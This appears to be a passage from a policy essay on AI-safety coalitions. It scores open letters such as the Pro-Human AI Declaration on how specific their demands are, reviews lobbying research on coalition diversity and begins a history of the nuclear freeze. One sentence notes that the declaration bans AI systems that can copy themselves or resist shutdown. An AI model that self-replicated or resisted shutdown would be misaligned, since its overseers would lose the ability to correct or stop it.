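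Seventy of the signatories left public comments, which show how much people who signed the same text could disagree. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might urgently need a coordinated slowdown or even an "indefinite ban" on AI development. Dawn Song of Meta called deliberate pacing "heavy-handed" and said we may never need it. David Clyde of OpenAI feared every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future, while Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead. Grace Atwood of Anthropic took slowing down to mean putting more of the industry's capabilities into safety, not doing less research and development.

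Some of this disagreement is open, because people who expect to need a slowdown and people who hope to avoid one can sincerely agree to prepare for one. Dean Ball, who had complained that the superintelligence statement would be a bad idea if anyone worked out the details, signed this letter. He wrote that he didn't know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, but that we need a plan for how to do it.

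The views of those who signed the 2023 pause letter differed even more from its text. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, then students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked early signatories why they had signed. Relatively few respondents were mainly worried that AI would wipe out humanity, and many doubted that a six-month pause would happen or achieve much. Some signed to protest against the race between the big companies. A politician who assumed that all of them supported a six-month pause would have been wrong about many.

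### Agreeing on what to do but not on why

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has a more flattering theory of how people with clashing principles can agree. In the most useful form of what he calls an "incompletely theorized agreement", people agree on a particular outcome and leave the reasons for it unsettled. For example, two people can both vote for a law to protect endangered species, one because humans have duties to other species and the other because a rare plant might yield a medicine.

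Sunstein contrasts this with an incompletely specified agreement, in which people accept an abstract principle but disagree about what it means in practice. For example, nearly everyone in a democracy supports free speech, but people disagree about whether it covers hate speech or campaign spending.

This distinction matters for AI coalitions because only incomplete specification makes a demand vague. An evangelical pastor might think that an AI girlfriend insults human dignity, and a progressive might think that it exploits lonely customers. Both could still sign a demand that names a regulator, a deadline and a fine, as long as it left out their reasons. So a transpartisan coalition can, in principle, write a demand that scores six out of six.

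Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied Sunstein's idea to AI policy in *Bridging the Gap* (2021). The paper addresses the divide between researchers who focus on near-term problems, such as biased algorithms and facial recognition, and those who focus on the long-term effects of much more advanced AI. Stix and Maas suspected that people exaggerate this divide. They argued that even if it is real, the two communities could cooperate on policies both have reason to want, without first agreeing on whose problem matters more.

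Two groups could both support a law that gives outside auditors access to AI models, one to look for discrimination and the other to look for dangerous capabilities. But disagreements about the law's purpose tend to come back later. If the auditors have money for only one kind of test, the groups have to discuss their priorities after all, and a text that leaves out the reasons for the law won't help them. Stix and Maas were also writing about a divide between research communities, which may be easier to bridge than one between political parties.

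The October 2025 superintelligence statement comes close to what Sunstein had in mind. Above the statement, the Future of Life Institute listed fears ranging from economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties to national security risks and extinction. The demand mentions none of them, so Bannon and Rice could support the prohibition for unrelated reasons. However, the conditions for lifting it are incompletely specified. Two people can both insist on "strong public buy-in" when one means a poll and the other a referendum.

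### How the Pro-Human AI Declaration was made

The most ambitious attempt at a shared text is the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which the Future of Life Institute published on 4 March 2026. In the preceding months, Max Tegmark had talked to potential allies and invited some of them to a trial meeting in Manhattan. About 90 people then met at a Marriott in New Orleans from 26 to 28 January. They didn't know who else was coming until they walked into the room, according to Nguyen (2026), in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, an article for The Verge. The participants included church leaders, conservative academics, union representatives, progressives who had urged Bernie Sanders to run for president, and broadcasters from the MAGA right.

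The organisers deliberately invited nobody from the AI industry. This broke with the institute's past, because Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis had all endorsed the 23 principles that came out of its 2017 conference at Asilomar in California. Emilia Javorsky, who runs the institute's futures programme, told Nguyen that corporate interests tend to dominate such meetings.

The Future of Life Institute's website for the meeting lists about 100 people, including a dozen of the institute's own staff. Many others came from organisations that already campaigned on AI or technology, so the guests were not a random sample of the American left and right. This makes it less surprising that they agreed so quickly, though it surprised Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Bannon's show. At least 94% of attendees approved each position in the declaration.

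That figure is compatible with a lot of disagreement. If 94% of 90 people approve a clause, about five don't. Across 33 clauses, there could have been as many as 165 objections, or almost two per person. Every clause could therefore have been overwhelmingly popular even if no attendee liked the whole text. If each attendee had instead had a veto and had independently accepted each clause with a probability of 98%, only about five of the 33 would have survived.

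In the PDF version of the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), the organisers dealt with the remaining objections in a single line by having signatories agree only "with the spirit" of the principles. Someone who rejects one clause can therefore sign in good conscience, and nobody can tell from the list of signatories which clause that person rejected.

The declaration has five sections, which cover human control, concentration of power, the human experience, liberty and corporate accountability. It shows signs of all three drafting methods. The clauses on protecting children reflect an obvious overlap in the groups' views. Others look like trades, with religious groups getting a clause about family and faith communities, progressives getting one against AI monopolies, and AI safety groups getting a ban on superintelligence and on systems that can copy themselves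 or resist shutdown. Some of the wording is vague enough for anyone to accept. AI's economic benefits "should be shared broadly", which could mean higher taxes on AI companies or cheaper goods. AI monopolies "that concentrate power, stifle innovation, and imperil entrepreneurship" must be avoided, which could mean all monopolies or only those that do such harm.

Several clauses, however, are quite demanding and hard to describe as the lowest common denominator. Chatbots would have to be tested before release for effects such as increased suicidal thoughts. Before anyone develops highly autonomous systems, overseers with the authority to prohibit them would have to review them. The clauses also call for criminal penalties for executives responsible for AI that causes catastrophic harm.

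The published declaration has 33 principles. Some reports give the number as 34, probably because the draft on the meeting's website contains the clause on honesty about AI capabilities twice. The draft is otherwise almost identical to the published principles, so there is no sign that anyone weakened them between the two versions. But the draft is undated and may already have included the changes that attendees asked for in New Orleans.

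A small discrepancy hints that the text was watered down. Allen told Nguyen that the attendees had quickly agreed that autonomous lethal weapons should not rely on AI alone. The published principles contain no such rule and only forbid AI systems that can control weapons of mass destruction. Allen may have been describing the conversation instead of the text, or somebody may have narrowed the clause.

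The other discrepancy is that the 2025 statement would keep the ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that its development "will be done" safely, while the declaration only requires them to agree that it "can be done" safely. The new condition is easier to meet, because a company could know how to build something safely and still skip the precautions. I'm not confident that a broader coalition caused this change, or that anyone noticed it.

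The AFL-CIO Tech Institute found another way to sign a text that didn't contain everything it wanted. The institute is a separate body from the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions. It added a supplemental statement, which appears below *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) on the declaration's website. The statement supported "the spirit" of the principles, endorsed the five section headings and added eight policies, including stronger collective bargaining, copyright protection and a role for workers in AI research and development. In it, the institute also refused to concede that the adoption of AI is inevitable.

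A side statement like this lets a union put its demands on record without asking a conservative church to vote for them, but both the church and Congress can ignore it. It also leaves outsiders less certain about what the union movement has endorsed. The Future of Life Institute at first told The Verge that the AFL-CIO itself had signed, and the article was later corrected.

Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, missed the meeting but helped draft the declaration. She saw it as the mission statement of a "key demanding coalition" that could put more pressure on lawmakers than her union could alone. She said that "you start with a statement of principles", which suggests she didn't expect the text to serve as a bill.

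The declaration's website lists 908 people and 313 organisations as signatories. Most of them can't have been in New Orleans, and they had to accept the text as written. The signatories include Bannon, Rice and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, so a prominent AI executive signed even though industry was excluded from the drafting.

### Six texts compared

Another letter is a useful comparison because its signatories all come from one side of politics. Humans First began as an attempt to unite left and right, and in March 2026 its organisers included Jeremy Ornstein, formerly of the climate group Sunrise Movement. A month later it relaunched as a conservative organisation under the Tea Party activist Amy Kremer, as the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reported.

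In May, the group sent Donald Trump a letter with more than 60 signatories, including Bannon and Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute. About three dozen were church leaders, according to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of 'potentially dangerous' AI systems*. The signatories supported "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval of potentially dangerous frontier AI systems" before deployment, and compared this with the controls on nuclear materials and aircraft. They wanted Trump to impose the tests by executive order, according to The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models*.

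The table shows how all six texts score on the six-part test for specificity. The Pro-Human AI Declaration is hard to score because its clauses vary widely in specificity, so the table uses its most specific one, on testing chatbots.

| | Pause letter (March 2023) | Extinction statement (May 2023) | Superintelligence statement (October 2025) | Pro-Human AI Declaration (March 2026) | Humans First letter (May 2026) | Pacing the Frontier (July 2026) |
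|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | Mainly researchers and technologists | Many professions, heads of rival AI labs | Left and right, many professions | Left and right, unions, churches | MAGA activists and clergy | Staff of rival AI companies |
| Addressee | Yes: all AI labs | No | No | No | Yes: Trump | Yes: US government |
| Required act | Yes: pause training | No | Yes: stop development | Yes: test for mental health harms | Yes: test and approve | No: "support" an effort |
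| Trigger or threshold | Yes: above GPT-4 | No | Yes, roughly: superintelligence | Yes: chatbots | No: "potentially dangerous" | No |
| Deadline | Yes: now, for at least six months | No | No | Yes: before release | Yes: before release | No |
| Enforcer | No: just "governments" | No | No | No | No: just "government" | No |
| Penalty | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Score | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
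| Stringency | High but temporary | None | Very high, but perhaps not for years | High | High | None yet |

Some of these scores are debatable. "More powerful than GPT-4" is less exact than it looks, because the signatories didn't say how to measure power. The declaration would score lower on most of its other clauses. The trustworthiness clause, which says AI should be "free from perverse private or authoritarian interests", scores zero.

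The superintelligence statement and the declaration, which have the most ideologically diverse signatories, average 2.5 for specificity, while the other four texts average 2. Without the points that the pause letter and the superintelligence statement received for rough thresholds, the averages are 2 and 1.75, so the more diverse pair still scores higher. These scores don't show that diversity reliably makes demands vaguer, though six texts are far too few to show that it is harmless.

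The three texts from the Future of Life Institute allow a slightly better comparison, because the same organisation was behind all of them. In 2023, it addressed a mostly technical audience and produced a demand that scores 4. In 2025, it assembled a much broader group behind a demand that scores 2, because it dropped the addressee and the deadline. Those omissions may have diluted the demand, but it also became much stricter, going from a six-month pause to a ban with no end date. The institute may also have changed its approach because the labs had ignored the first letter, and not because of who would sign the second.

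Bannon signed the superintelligence statement, the declaration and the Humans First letter, so we can also compare what he accepted alongside different cosigners. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said the Humans First letter "takes us next level" because it called for mandatory testing and government approval. But the declaration was already about as strict. Its oversight clause calls for a review before highly autonomous systems are developed, whereas the Humans First signatories wanted approval before deployment. A broader coalition doesn't seem to have weakened the demands here.

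The coalition's breadth may have made the declaration less clear about who is in charge. The Humans First letter gives the decision to the government, while the declaration refers to "independent oversight", which a progressive might read as a new federal agency and a libertarian as private auditors. This is the best candidate in the six texts for a detail lost because the coalition was broad, although it is odd that the conservatives were the ones who explicitly asked for government approval.

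Senior figures from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the two weakest texts, the extinction statement and *Pacing the Frontier*, which score 0 and 1 and would not restrict any company today. Neither coalition formed mainly to unite left and right. Getting signatures from leaders of the companies that a law would regulate seems to have weakened the texts more than getting them from both parties, though these leaders may also have had honest doubts about stricter demands.

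The two broadest texts leave out several things that any law would have to settle. Neither names an agency to enforce the rules or sets a numerical threshold, such as an amount of computing power, for which models are covered. They also take no position on preemption, even though Congress has been arguing about it for more than a year.

Breadth can't fully explain the first two gaps, because the narrower letters also lack a named agency and a numerical threshold. Open letters are short, and most signatories have no expertise in administrative law. *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026), by contrast, comes from a single advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). ARI wanted the government to rely on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already has agreements with the leading labs, until Congress creates a dedicated agency. It also listed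 capabilities that reviewers should consider before deployment, including autonomous AI research and influence operations. A group of policy specialists writing on its own behalf can be this precise, but we can't tell how much of the precision comes from expertise and how much from not having to consult anyone.

The omission of preemption is harder to explain. Bannon and Sanders both opposed the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws, so a clause against preemption might well have been popular with both wings of the coalition. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute's side statement calls on "federal, state, and local leaders" to act, but the declaration does not mention the states. Perhaps the drafters wanted principles that would outlast the current bills. Or perhaps some signatories would give up state laws in exchange for strict federal ones, and others would not. Both groups can support the declaration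 as it stands, but they would have to choose whether to support a bill like the House draft, which would override state laws for three years.

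## What studies of lobbying find about diversity and success

Political scientists have compared thousands of bills and regulations to see whether the ones with diverse supporters do better. Support from diverse interests usually goes with success, though the advantage is often small. Few researchers have measured diversity of party or ideology, and their results are mixed.

Researchers haven't settled even the simpler question of whether groups gain influence by working together. In *Lobbying coalitions and their determinants*, Pritoni, Bitonti and Montalbano reviewed 80 articles from 1985 to 2023 and found prominent studies on both sides. They also found that researchers use the word "coalition" in three ways. Some mean every group on the same side of an issue, most mean groups that coordinate what they do, and a few mean only formal organisations. Bannon and Rice would belong to the same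 coalition in the first sense but probably not in the other two.

### Industries and causes

Most bills in Congress die in committee. Geoff Lorenz theorizes that committee chairs save their limited time for bills that could eventually pass, and judge a bill's prospects partly by who supports it. If nurses, farmers and churches all want a bill, it probably has support in many districts.

Lorenz (2017), in *Prioritized Interests*, measured this support by subtracting the interest diversity of each bill's opponents from that of its supporters. A bill backed by a broad coalition therefore scores near zero if an equally broad one opposes it.

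He then analysed more than 4,700 bills introduced between 2005 and 2014. Committees were more likely to take up a bill if its supporters were diverse, and in LegBranch he called the difference substantial. Large coalitions tended to do worse than small ones, other things being equal. Donations from political action committees, which interest groups use to give money to candidates, made no measurable difference. Diversity helped more under divided government, when a bill has to satisfy a wider range of politicians and its prospects are harder to judge.

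Lorenz's examples are two Republican bills from 2017. The groups that opposed the repeal of Barack Obama's health care law were much more diverse than those that supported the repeal, and it failed. More groups opposed that year's tax cut than supported it, but the supporters were more diverse, and the tax cut passed. Diversity may not fully explain these outcomes, since it is also easier to persuade senators to cut taxes than to take away health insurance.

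Different endorsements seem to matter at different stages. In *Cue-Taking in Congress*, Box-Steffensmeier, Christenson and Craig studied almost 94,000 letters that members of the House of Representatives sent each other from 1999 to 2010 to ask for support. They found 6,633 bills that the letters promoted and noted which interest groups the letters named as supporters. They judged how well connected a group was by which other groups had signed the same Supreme Court briefs.

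Early on, an endorsement from one well-connected group helped a bill attract many more cosponsors. The model predicted 33 cosponsors for a bill whose only endorsers were poorly connected, and 51 for a bill endorsed by Planned Parenthood, one of the best-connected groups. A sponsor would have needed 61 endorsements from ordinary groups to get the same number. But when the full House voted, a bill's chance of passing depended on how many groups had endorsed it, not on how well connected they were. A bill with no endorsements had a 9% chance of passing, compared with 10% for a bill with ten and 20% for a bill with 75.

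Box-Steffensmeier and colleagues found that the number of endorsements did not reliably predict whether a committee would approve a bill, which fits Lorenz's finding that large coalitions don't impress committee chairs. But they counted groups without measuring how much the groups differed. Seventy-five endorsements could all come from local farmers' associations, and the 51 cosponsors of a bill that Planned Parenthood supports could all be Democrats.

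Butler and Miller (2022), in *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?*, pointed out that few studies connect lobbying to what finally happens to a bill, because few legislatures publish which groups took which side. They used records from Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin, which do. California's records are also unusually good, because committee staff list every organisation that has sent a letter for or against a bill. These lists cover 33,176 bills from 1997 to 2018 and sort the organisations into 14 types, such as businesses, unions and professional associations. The diversity of each bill's supporters can then be calculated as

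diversity = 1 − (s₁² + s₂² + … + s₁₄²)

where each s is the share of supporters that belong to one type. Ten unions score 0. Five unions and five businesses score 1 − (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5, and adding five professional associations brings the score to 0.67. A conservative campaign group and a progressive one would probably count as the same type, so an alliance between them would score 0.

In California, large coalitions and diverse coalitions were both more likely to get their bills through the legislature. Each extra supporter raised the odds of passage by 1% to 3%, and a one-point increase in a coalition's diversity score raised them by 20% to 25%. The highest possible score is below 1, so any actual gain from diversity is smaller than that. For example, if a bill has a 50% chance of passing with the support of ten unions, replacing five of them with businesses would raise its chance to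 about 53%.

Coalitions that were both very large and very diverse gained less than the sum of the separate benefits of size and diversity, and the shortfall was greater when they included groups representing racial minorities. This extra penalty was no longer statistically significant among the quarter of bills whose supporters had most often been on the same side before. That suggests groups representing racial minorities gain from a big, mixed coalition mainly when they already know their partners, but the estimate for these bills was still negative, and a penalty is harder to detect in a smaller sample.

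Two police reform bills in California fit this pattern. One failed with 66 supporting organisations of six types, and the other, Assembly Bill 392, passed with more than 200 of eight types. Asian Americans Advancing Justice, a civil rights group, supported both. It had previously sided 27 times with a union that supported the successful bill and 13 times with a union that supported the failed one. This comparison covers only a few of the organisations, so it illustrates the pattern but is a weak test of it.

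In the most discouraging study, Matt Grossmann and Kurt Pyle examined more than 17,000 bills introduced in Congress over four years and found that interest group coalitions and lobbying had little influence on what happened to a bill, whether the groups supported or opposed it. Grossmann had expected support to help at least some, according to Michigan State University's *Special interest groups bipartisan in Congress, MSU scholar finds* (2009). The conflict with the study of House letters is smaller than it seems, because in that study ten endorsements raised a bill's chance of passing by only one percentage point.

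These statistics reveal little about how coalition members help each other. In *Strange Bedfellows* (2017), the political scientist Robin Phinney examines how advocates for poor people lobbied before the American welfare reform of 1996. The advocates had little money, so they worked with many kinds of partners who could contribute other resources and pass on information. They also chose different partners for different issues.

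One such issue was the "family cap", a proposal to deny extra benefits to mothers who had another child while on welfare. Antipoverty groups thought it would hurt children, and opponents of abortion feared that it would lead to more abortions. In September 1995, Senate moderates removed the cap from their bill. The alliance only had to agree to oppose the cap. It did not prevent the wider reform, which liberal groups had asked Bill Clinton to veto.

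### Crowded issues and quiet ones

Diversity may help a coalition only when many others are lobbying on the same issue. Junk studied 122 coalitions on 50 issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Diverse coalitions were significantly more likely than homogeneous ones to get the policy they wanted on issues that attracted many lobbyists, but less likely to on issues that attracted few.

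Junk had predicted this for two reasons. Politicians have more to fear from an unpopular decision when many organised groups are watching, so they value signs of broad support. Strong competition also gives coalition members more reason to overcome their differences. On a quiet issue, a few dairy companies that want the same change to a labelling rule can explain it to the ministry without first negotiating with environmentalists.

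Each issue had fewer than three coalitions on average, so the result depends heavily on comparisons between issues. The difference between crowded and quiet issues might therefore reflect something else about them, such as how technical they are.

Dwidar analysed comments that organisations had signed together on nearly 350 rules that American federal agencies proposed between 2005 and 2015. She found that coalitions had more influence when an issue was less salient. This could be compatible with Junk's finding, despite the apparent conflict, because Dwidar's finding is about coalitions in general, while Junk compared diverse coalitions with homogeneous ones. A coalition of any kind might find it easier to influence an obscure rule, while diversity gives it an additional advantage mainly when the issue is crowded.

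Agencies were more likely to adopt recommendations from coalitions that combined different kinds of organisation, and from larger and better-funded coalitions. They did not favour bipartisan coalitions or those dominated by business.

Dwidar (2021) got a similar result in *Coalitional Lobbying and Intersectional Representation in American Rulemaking*, a study of advocacy for people who face more than one kind of disadvantage, such as poor women of colour. Groups were more likely to take up these people's interests when they worked in coalitions. However, their influence depended on the coalition's characteristics, including how varied its member organisations were and how much money it had, rather than on coalition work alone.

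In *Power to the Partners*, in Stanford Social Innovation Review, Dwidar described a larger project covering 1,700 coalitions. She concluded that coalitions that regularly succeed have members with different backgrounds and specialties, and are organised so that members can learn from each other and adapt. Her account of why diversity helps is more practical than the signalling theory. If a union knows workplaces and a research group knows statistics, their joint comment on a proposed rule may be better than what either would have written alone.

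### Party and ideology

Heaney and Leifeld give the best evidence that partisan diversity is useful within a coalition. They identified the 171 most active groups in American health policy in 2003. To find out which party each group was closer to, they asked 95 congressional staffers which groups they regularly dealt with and considered reliable. A group's score was the number of Republican staffers who named it minus the number of Democratic staffers who did, and scores ranged from −16 to 17.

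They then interviewed a representative of each of 74 coalitions and asked which members led its work. They measured partisan diversity as the standard deviation of the members' scores, which shows how far scores typically are from the average. When this was one point higher, the odds that any given member was named as a leader were 30% higher. On average, about a quarter of a coalition's members were leaders, so a one-point increase would raise that share to about 31%.

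Diversity in the members' age, lobbying budgets and type had no significant effect. The effect of partisan diversity was stronger on controversial issues, which is encouraging for AI campaigners. The researchers' explanation is that groups put more effort into a coalition that looks likely to succeed, and support from both parties makes success look more likely. They did not test whether the diverse coalitions won.

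A coalition can also score high on partisan diversity without uniting left and right. If half the members score 0 and the other half score 17, the standard deviation is 8.5, close to the highest in the study, even though no member leans Democratic. The Health Benefits Coalition, one of the diverse coalitions that Heaney and Leifeld describe, combined moderate business associations with highly partisan ones, and eight of its 12 members were leaders. Its members included the Chamber of Commerce and the Business Roundtable, which are closer to each other politically than Bannon and Rice are.

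*Party Differences in Response to Interest Group Signals*, a master's thesis by Love (2021), comes closest to measuring how lawmakers respond to ideological diversity. Love studied what made members of Congress cosponsor more than 6,000 bills from 2007 to 2017. He used ideological scores that placed interest groups and legislators on the same scale, from −4 to 4, with higher scores for conservatives. For each legislator and bill, he counted only the groups that had announced their support before the legislator signed on as a cosponsor.

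As a coalition's ideological spread widened, Democrats became less likely to cosponsor its bill and Republicans more likely. Love had expected diversity to put off Democrats more than Republicans, but he had not expected it to attract Republicans. He suggested that Democrats find it harder to tell whom to trust because they deal with many single-issue groups, while Republicans hear from fewer groups with broader conservative agendas. Groups on the Democratic side contradicted each other on 8.7% of bills, compared with 6.5% on the Republican side, a gap that seems too small to explain such different reactions.

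The two parties may have been reacting to what the bills said rather than to the diversity of the coalitions, if many of the diverse coalitions consisted of businesses that wanted weaker regulation and a few unions that wanted to protect jobs. In 2011, for example, the Chamber of Commerce and the electrical workers' union both supported a bill to nullify several pollution rules. The bill attracted 86 Republican and 18 Democratic cosponsors.

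Legislators of both parties were also less likely to cosponsor a bill if its supporters were, on average, ideologically far from them. Suppose four groups with an ideology score of −1 support a bill, and the campaign recruits four more with a score of 1. The average moves from −1 to 0 and the standard deviation rises from 0 to 1. The average is now further from a Democrat with a score of −1 and closer to a Republican with a score of 1. Both this shift and the wider spread make the Democrat less likely to cosponsor the bill and the Republican more likely.

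If the same holds for AI, recruiting conservatives would attract Republican cosponsors but lose some Democratic ones. That exchange is worthwhile for a bill that already has nearly all the Democratic support it can get, but not for one whose sponsors are still trying to win over their own party.

Love also found that Democrats were more likely to cosponsor when a coalition included a group active on many bills, such as the AFL-CIO, but this made little difference to Republicans. Including a union federation in a coalition might therefore reassure some of the Democrats put off by its conservative groups, although Love did not test that combination.

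In 2009, Grossmann and Casey Dominguez found that alliances on bills had no partisan structure and that groups allied with different parties joined many of the same coalitions, according to Michigan State University. If so, bipartisan lists of lobbying groups are common in Washington, and a senator can't learn much from one. However, Love cites later research in which groups' positions on bills were about as polarised as those of members of Congress.

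Dwidar found that agencies don't favour bipartisan coalitions, but bipartisanship may still help in Congress. A committee chair needs votes from other politicians, often including some from the other party. Agency officials can adopt a rule without a vote in Congress, so they have less reason to care which party a group is close to. Heaney and Leifeld expected partisan diversity to matter less in agencies that feel little electoral pressure.

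### Why a diverse coalition may get too much credit

Mild and popular bills attract diverse supporters, but they would be more likely than other bills to pass even without that support. This can make comparisons between diverse and narrow coalitions misleading. Suppose, for example, that a legislature considers 100 mild bills and 100 strict ones. Mild bills pass 40% of the time and strict bills 10%, whoever supports them. Diverse coalitions support 60 of the mild bills but only 20 of the strict ones, and narrow coalitions support the rest.

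Of the 80 bills with diverse supporters, 26 pass (24 mild and 2 strict), or 33%. Of the 120 bills with narrow supporters, 24 pass (16 mild and 8 strict), or 20%. A researcher who compared the two rates would conclude that diversity greatly improves a bill's chances, even though it had no effect on any of these bills.

Campaigners may also look for unusual allies because a bill is in trouble, which would bias the results the other way and make diversity look less useful than it is. In the studies that Pritoni and colleagues reviewed, groups were more likely to form coalitions on prominent and contentious issues. Researchers can adjust for some differences between bills, such as whether the sponsor belongs to the majority party, but not for everything that makes a bill easy or hard to pass.

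The records are also selective. Love's list of bills came from MapLight, a non-profit that collects interest groups' public statements, and was more likely to include bills that had made some progress in Congress. Love counted only groups that had taken a position before a legislator signed, so they could not have been following that legislator, but the groups and the legislator may have liked the bill for the same reason.

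An experiment avoids this problem because the researcher decides who supports what. LaPira did this in a simulation where the same congressional staffers responded to both credible and non-credible coalitions. But a simulation can only measure what staffers say they would prioritise, and researchers can't randomly assign groups like the Chamber of Commerce to support real bills.

The studies are even less useful for judging whether diversity waters down a coalition's demands, because they record whether the coalition got what it asked for, or whether its bill advanced, but not how much it asked for.

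| Study | Kind of diversity | What counts as success | Result for more diverse coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz | Industries, causes and identities | A committee takes up the bill | Better |
| California bills | Types of organisation | Both chambers pass the bill | Slightly better |
| Junk | Types of interest | The coalition gets the policy it wants | Better on crowded issues, worse on quiet ones |
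| Dwidar | Types of organisation | An agency adopts the recommendation | Better |
| Dwidar | Party | An agency adopts the recommendation | No better |
| Heaney and Leifeld | Party | More members lead the coalition's work | Better |
| Love | Ideology | A member of Congress cosponsors | Worse with Democrats, better with Republicans |

Most of these studies would count a coalition as completely successful if it cut its demand in half and got all of what remained. For example, Assembly Bill 392, the California police bill, appears in the data simply as a bill that passed, although its author removed the original definition of when deadly force is "necessary". The main police organisations then dropped their opposition, and Black Lives Matter withdrew its support.

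Sponsors may also change a bill's text to win endorsements. According to Box-Steffensmeier and colleagues, congressional offices that want a group's endorsement show it the bill before introducing it, wait for its comments and make any changes it requests. Some offices decide that this isn't worth the trouble or refuse the changes. So a bill with 75 endorsements may have been through many rounds of edits, and its higher chance of passing could partly result from those edits.

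We can estimate how much dilution would be worth accepting to gain endorsements. Suppose a bill would prevent ten serious accidents a year if it became law. With no endorsements, it has a 9% chance of passing the House, so if we ignore the Senate and the president, its expected benefit is 0.9 accidents prevented a year. With 75 endorsements, its chance is 20%, so a diluted version that prevented only 4.5 accidents a year would have the same expected benefit. The sponsors could therefore give up a little more than half of the bill's effect. With ten endorsements, its chance is 10%, and they could give up only a tenth.

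This calculation favors broad coalitions because it assumes that the endorsements cause the whole difference in the bill's chances. It also leaves out whether a weak law would make a stronger one easier to pass or give politicians an excuse to do nothing more. Still, it suggests that a few extra endorsers are rarely worth a major concession, unless one is unusually influential.

### How far this applies to AI

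Junk's results suggest that a diverse coalition should have an advantage on crowded issues. Junk measured crowding by how many lobbyists were active on each specific issue, not by how much the public cared. AI regulation as a whole is clearly crowded, but some specific issues within it may not be. Preemption is crowded, since technology companies, state politicians, unions and children's groups all have a stake in it. The definition of a reportable safety incident may attract only a few specialists. On questions like that, a small group of like-minded experts might do better than a broad alliance, even if the public is very worried about AI.

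Lorenz's results apply to bills, and most of the famous AI statements don't resemble bills. A committee chair can't take up the Statement on Superintelligence, because it contains no legislative text to amend. Support from unions, churches and AI researchers should be more useful for a concrete proposal, such as the draft by Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte.

The diversity of the opponents matters too. If only AI companies and their investors oppose a bill, a broad coalition has a large advantage on Lorenz's measure. That advantage shrinks if banks, hospitals and manufacturers that use AI decide the bill would burden them too. Campaigners may gain as much by keeping these industries neutral as by recruiting another surprising supporter. Exempting companies that merely use AI could keep them neutral without weakening the rules for the few companies that build the most capable models.

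Some AI coalitions may be too new to get the full benefit of their diversity. Many of the people who drafted the Pro-Human AI Declaration met for the first time in New Orleans. In California, diversity looked most useful among organisations that had often taken the same side before. Heaney and Leifeld likewise found that groups were more likely to take the lead when they and their partners also belonged to other coalitions together. Neither result proves that familiarity causes success, since groups may keep working together because they have won before.

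If Congress passes an AI law, an agency will probably decide the details. Dwidar's findings suggest that a joint comment from engineers, unions and consumer groups would influence the agency more than one from a Republican group and a Democratic group of the same type. The alliances that help pass the law may not be the best at shaping how it works.

Lorenz's finding that donations made no difference is the hardest to apply to AI. He counted contributions from political action committees and looked only at whether congressional committees took up bills. He did not study independent spending on election campaigns, which is how the Guardrails Alliance spent its money in 2026. A senator might ignore a modest donation but worry about millions of dollars of hostile advertisements.

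## From a popular demand to a binding decision: the nuclear freeze

The lobbying studies record whether a bill passed, but not what its supporters conceded. The American campaign for a nuclear freeze in the early 1980s provides some of that missing evidence, because several versions of its demand survive, along with the votes on them. The campaigners wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop adding to their nuclear arsenals. They won over most of the public and eventually the House of Representatives, but the two governments never negotiated a freeze.

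### Forsberg's Call

Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher in Massachusetts, wrote the original demand. In 1979, several peace groups wanted the United States to stop producing and deploying nuclear weapons, whatever the Soviets did. Forsberg told them that if they asked both countries to stop, "the great majority of the American people would completely agree with you", according to the historian Lawrence Wittner in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*. Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable* quotes her as saying that the goal "had to be simple, effective and bilateral in order to involve people".

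So Forsberg designed the demand to appeal to a broad audience before most of that audience had heard of it. Whether she diluted it is debatable, because a mutual freeze would have covered Soviet weapons as well as American ones but could not have taken effect until the Soviet Union agreed.

Forsberg's "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", published in April 1980, proposed a "mutual freeze on the testing, production, and deployment of nuclear weapons" (quoted by the historian Henry Maar in *A Force to be Reckoned With*). It earns three of the six points for specificity because it has an addressee (the two governments), a required act (stop testing, making and deploying) and a reasonably clear statement of what the freeze covers. The core proposal has no date, enforcer or penalty. An enforcer and a penalty are a lot to ask of an agreement between superpowers, since no authority stands above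 them.

### Who joined

Local activists put the freeze on the ballot in western Massachusetts in November 1980, earlier than the movement's leaders wanted. It won in 59 of 62 towns. Ronald Reagan, who was about to begin a large nuclear build-up, carried 33 communities there the same day, and 30 of them also voted for the freeze.

The organisers then worked hard to look mainstream. They turned down offers of office space from peace groups on the East Coast and set up their headquarters in St. Louis. According to Wittner, every major religious body except the fundamentalist denominations came to support the freeze, as did 25 national unions and the associations of nurses and school administrators. Many of these organisations had never taken a position on defence before. By November 1983, more than 370 city councils and one or both chambers of 23 state legislatures had also endorsed the freeze.

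The coalition was less uniform than this list suggests. The AFL-CIO eventually endorsed the freeze, but in 1982 it declined to back California's ballot measure because it wanted the Senate to first ratify SALT II, a 1979 treaty to limit missile launchers and bombers. Among evangelical Christians, the preacher Billy Graham spoke for the freeze and Jerry Falwell, the founder of the Moral Majority, campaigned against it. A Gallup poll found evangelicals favoured the freeze by more than three to one.

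On 12 June 1982, nearly a million people attended a rally in New York, the largest political demonstration in American history up to then. That autumn, freeze measures passed in nine of the ten states that voted on them, failing only in Arizona. Some accounts give the figure as eight out of nine because they leave out Wisconsin, which voted in September. California's measure passed by just 52% to 48%.

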